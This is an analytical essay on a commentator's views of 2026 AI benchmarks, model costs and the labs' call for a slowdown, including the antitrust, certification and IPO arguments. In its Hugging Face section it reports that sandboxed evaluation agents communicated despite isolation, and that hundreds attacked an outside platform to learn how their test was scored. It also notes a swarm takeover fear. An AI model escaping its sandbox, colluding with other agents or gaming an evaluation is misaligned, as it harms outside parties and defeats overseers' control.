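OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with some nearly perfect benchmark results. Palmer had dismissed Gemini's scores in 2023, but this time he compared OpenAI's figures with lower ones for the same model. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, it scored 100% on one version and 39% on another.

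ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unfamiliar puzzles, similar to simple video games, and the model has to work out the rules by acting and watching what happens. The harness can make this much easier for the same model. A basic harness shows the model the current screen and passes on its next move. A more elaborate one can keep a log of every move, let the model write notes to itself, and give it a code editor in which to test a theory about the rules before it acts.

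Both scores are accurate. The higher one shows what Astra can do with the right support, and the gap of about 37 points shows how much that success depends on the support. Gemini Ultra's exam result in 2023 had a similar weakness, but its gap was much smaller. A company that plans to run Astra in its own software should not expect the higher score until it has tested Astra there.

The ExploitBench scores differ because they come from different tests. Two versions of a benchmark can share a name but have very different tasks, so a model can solve everything in one and fail most of the other. Once a model has a perfect score on one version, only the version with the 39% score can show whether the next model is better. The lower score is only a small relief for a security team, since an attacker needs just one working exploit.

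Astra also came with a claim that AI had reached AGI. Palmer responded by comparing definitions of the term and gave no verdict. Whether the claim holds depends largely on the definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Results on puzzles and exploits are weak evidence of that, because most paid work involves colleagues, customers and goals that change halfway through. Another tradition, which includes the ARC tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant evidence by that standard, but a reader still has to decide whether the elaborate harness counts as part of the system.

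Palmer's restraint was sensible, because the AGI label doesn't help a company decide whether to let Astra handle its invoices. He could also have told readers which of the definitions Astra met, since that can be answered even when there is no answer to whether it is AGI.

### What a finished job costs

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, Palmer argued that the cost of a project includes failed attempts and the people who check the results. His June advice had left this out. The $16 in the table is the price of one attempt, whether or not the result is good.

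The cost of a usable result is the price of an attempt plus the price of checking it, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose, using made-up success rates, that Opus 4.8 succeeds at a job half the time and Fable 5.2 succeeds 80% of the time. Opus then needs two attempts on average, at $10 each, and Fable needs 1.25, at $16 each, so both come to $20 in fees before the cost of checking.

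If a lawyer charges $40 to check each attempt, a usable result costs $100 with Opus and $70 with Fable, because the lawyer has to check more failed attempts from Opus. Where software can check the result for almost nothing, as with some programming tasks, the two models still cost the same. A small change in the success rates also matters. If Opus succeeded 70% of the time, its total would drop to about $71 and most of Fable's advantage would disappear. The calculation also assumes that the lawyer catches every failure, and one missed bad contract could cost more than all the tokens.

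## Palmer's case against the labs' call for a slowdown

On 27 September 2026 Palmer published "The AI Slowdown Is a Sales Pitch", his fullest commentary on the rivalry between the labs. He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published two weeks earlier in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI.

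Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because labs were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his proposal, training would continue throughout, and outside evaluators would work inside each leading lab with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting such evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

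Palmer thought the labs had commercial reasons for calling for a slowdown. He argued that they could slow down on their own but were instead asking for certification, which costs small rivals more, and for closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which hold prices down. He also argued that federal rules would make the labs' risks easier to price before they sold shares, and that alarm in the media helped them.

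He supported the argument with lobbying figures. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, an average of about $1.75 million a quarter, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter. These totals don't show how much either company spent on any one issue, because federal lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised without dividing the money among them. Anthropic also had other reasons to lobby, such as getting the government to lift its June order against Fable 5.

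Others had voiced the same suspicion before Palmer. In *Silicon Valley Discovered That AI Is Dangerous*, a column for the Israeli site ynet, Kahan (2026) accepted that the dangers were real but pointed to the labs' cash needs, their investors and the threat from open models. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, had been accusing Amodei of "regulatory capture" since at least August. Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get rules it liked, though the term usually describes a regulator that serves the companies it oversees.

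### Slowing down alone or together

Sacks also agreed with Palmer that a lab needs nobody's permission to slow down. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to do so and to stop asking for anything in return. In a retelling of a Bloomberg interview, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) quoted him as saying that safe products were a basic obligation and that the labs seemed to be bargaining over it.

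Amodei replies that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. Palmer's own habits show how this could happen, since he changed his keyboard shortcuts in 2025 when Claude gained web search. A customer who switches products for web search would probably also switch for a better model. A lab that delays a release for more testing therefore loses customers, while its rivals' models remain as risky as before.

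OpenAI's conduct partly supports Palmer's argument. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause was under way when Palmer's essay appeared, and it required neither a law nor an agreement with competitors. But a company gives up far less by stopping for eleven days over a security failure than by slowing down enough to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to have for safety research.

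Anthropic was in a better position than most to slow down first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point about the race to the bottom but noted that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leader is best able to wait, but it also gains the most from a joint slowdown that preserves everyone's position. Amodei was open about this, writing that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is close to what Palmer suspected.

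A joint slowdown carries a legal risk that a slowdown by one lab does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to improve products more slowly might count as one. Amodei therefore wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and the next day the company confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

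Four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from the executives' public statements. They did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. A court can find an agreement unlawful even if everyone involved was sincere, so the labs' worry about antitrust law was reasonable.

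The labs may not have needed a broad antitrust exemption. Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration was also critical. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking broad protection for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver.

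The difference matters for Palmer's argument because two labs that warn each other about a dangerous flaw still compete on price and quality. If they agree on how fast to improve their products, customers lose some of the benefit of competition, and someone outside the labs should decide whether the added safety is worth that loss. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether such cooperation needed any special protection.

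### Certification and small rivals

Palmer expected certification to hurt small companies more because its cost is largely fixed. If outside testing cost $2 million per model, a developer with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on one test, while a developer with $10 billion would spend 0.02%. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same case with the example of a ten-person start-up that cannot staff a complex compliance programme.

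Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. Amodei cites California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, as an example of risk assessment rules. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the ten-person start-up would escape them. But a threshold doesn't help a mid-sized company that is about to cross it, and large customers, like the companies Palmer's readers work for, might demand a certificate from suppliers that the law exempts.

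Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies in it. Air travel has grown greatly under strict certification, and two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners.

Sacks preferred to rely on product liability, which would make a company pay for the harm its model caused. This spares small developers the upfront cost of testing. But liability is less of a deterrent to a developer that couldn't pay for a disaster, and Amodei was worried about damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Sacks did accept some checks in advance, telling Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. On that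 point he was closer to Amodei than his talk of regulatory capture suggests.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Palmer's commercial explanation depends partly on open-weight models. If only the leading American labs slowed down, developers of open-weight models could catch up and undercut them. A lab that wanted to protect its prices would therefore need limits on open-weight models as well as on its closed competitors.

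The dispute had become heated by July. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks objected to describing Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. He said this would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, because American companies build on those models. He cited the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data.

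Safety is a reason to treat open-weight models differently. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in June, but nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Users with the right skills can also train away its safeguards. These risks justify careful testing before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, whatever Anthropic would gain from the rule.

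A rule based on what a model can do, such as helping to attack software, would apply to both open and closed models and leave most small open models unrestricted. Palmer's suspicion is much better founded against a rule restricting models suspected of copying a competitor's work, because that rule protects the competitor and does little for safety.

### Share sales and public alarm

Palmer's point about share sales depends on how investors treat uncertainty. Suppose a lab has an equal chance of facing no regulatory costs or $10 billion in costs. A rule certain to cost $5 billion has the same expected cost, but cautious investors would pay more for the company under that rule because it removes the risk of a $10 billion bill. A lab might therefore welcome a fairly expensive rule before it sells shares.

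When Anthropic went public on 19 November, no federal law required it to have its models certified. California's SB 53 was in force, but it mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The White House had obtained promises from the labs in September, but all of them were voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic sold 980 million shares in the base offering at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. The stock rose 17% on the first day.

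Anthropic was able to sell its shares without a federal regime. Palmer claimed that a regime would make the risks easier to price, which may still be true, since nobody can observe what investors would have paid under one. But if Anthropic mainly wanted certification for the offering, it would have had little reason to keep asking for it after the sale.

The alarm helped the labs less than Palmer's argument would suggest. A warning that a product is dangerously capable advertises its capability, but it also gives investors, plaintiffs and regulators something to worry about. In September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the labs' sincerity in seeking safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, Law360 reports in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Sacks told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers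 to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump belittled Amodei and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

Employees of AI companies had also called for a slowdown. In July more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing AI development. MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) put the number above 1,200. Many employees of AI companies own shares or options, so the signers had a financial interest too. But their letter came more than six weeks before Amodei's essay, so it is hard to argue that executives invented the concern for a share sale.

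A company's motive also doesn't determine whether its policy is sound. A lock manufacturer profits from warnings about burglary, but people may still need better locks. The motive is a good reason to look closely at the policy's details, especially who must comply and who decides when a model is safe.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident is the best evidence that the labs' concern was more than marketing. It began in a security evaluation. Mollick (2026) explains in *Agency and Agents* that to test how well their models can hack, labs remove the safeguards of the consumer versions and keep each agent in a "sandbox", a closed environment that is supposed to have no connection to the internet or to other agents. OpenAI's agents nevertheless broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

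METR, the evaluator whose measurements of long tasks were relevant to Palmer's 2025 forecast, investigated the incident. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those 700 seemed to have joined mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

Palmer discussed the incident in a separate post on "organizational intelligence". The phrase emphasizes what agents can do as a group, and METR's findings support that emphasis. A company that checks each of its agents separately could miss a problem that arises only when they share information. This matters to the businesses that Palmer's firm encourages to adopt claws, especially those that plan to run many at once.

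Others described the agents more dramatically. Amodei called them a "fanatically devoted collective", and *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous* (Pillay, 2026) reported researchers' concern that AI systems might develop cultures. In METR's account, the agents had a more ordinary motive. They were trying to find out how a test worked, which is a familiar way to cheat. The result was still serious, because the agents attacked an outside company in the process and OpenAI's isolation had failed to keep them apart.

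These facts don't depend on trusting Amodei, which weakens the idea that the call for a slowdown was only a sales pitch. He also admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which a sales pitch would normally leave out. The evidence is weaker for his fear that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing and cause enormous damage. METR's findings show that agents had coordinated in July, but they don't establish how soon a group could do what he feared.

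### Amodei's bill and the White House commitments

In November, Amodei (2026) made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He again rejected a general pause and said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily.

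The waiting period would apply to labs that have a much stronger model and enough computing power to start on its successor, including Anthropic, so it is difficult to explain as a burden on small rivals. A 90-day wait could take up a good part of the time between a lab's major releases. The leader would still benefit if everyone had to wait, because a competitor could not use that time to overtake it. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, but that charge fits the testing requirements better than the waiting period.

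Amodei's account of how safety practices spread also gives Palmer's case some support. He wrote that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies often became interested in the practice. He said this influence was strongest for a leading company. If he is right, Anthropic could do a fair amount by example before any law passed. It is less clear that customers would reward a lab for releasing its models late.

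On 29 September, two days after Palmer's essay, AI companies and Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

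This is not the outcome Palmer warned about, because six very large companies took on the costs and small developers took on none. Companies can also abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a law. Palmer could still turn out to be partly right if Congress later makes the standards due in January mandatory for everyone, since rules written around the largest companies' staff and budgets would be expensive for a start-up to follow.
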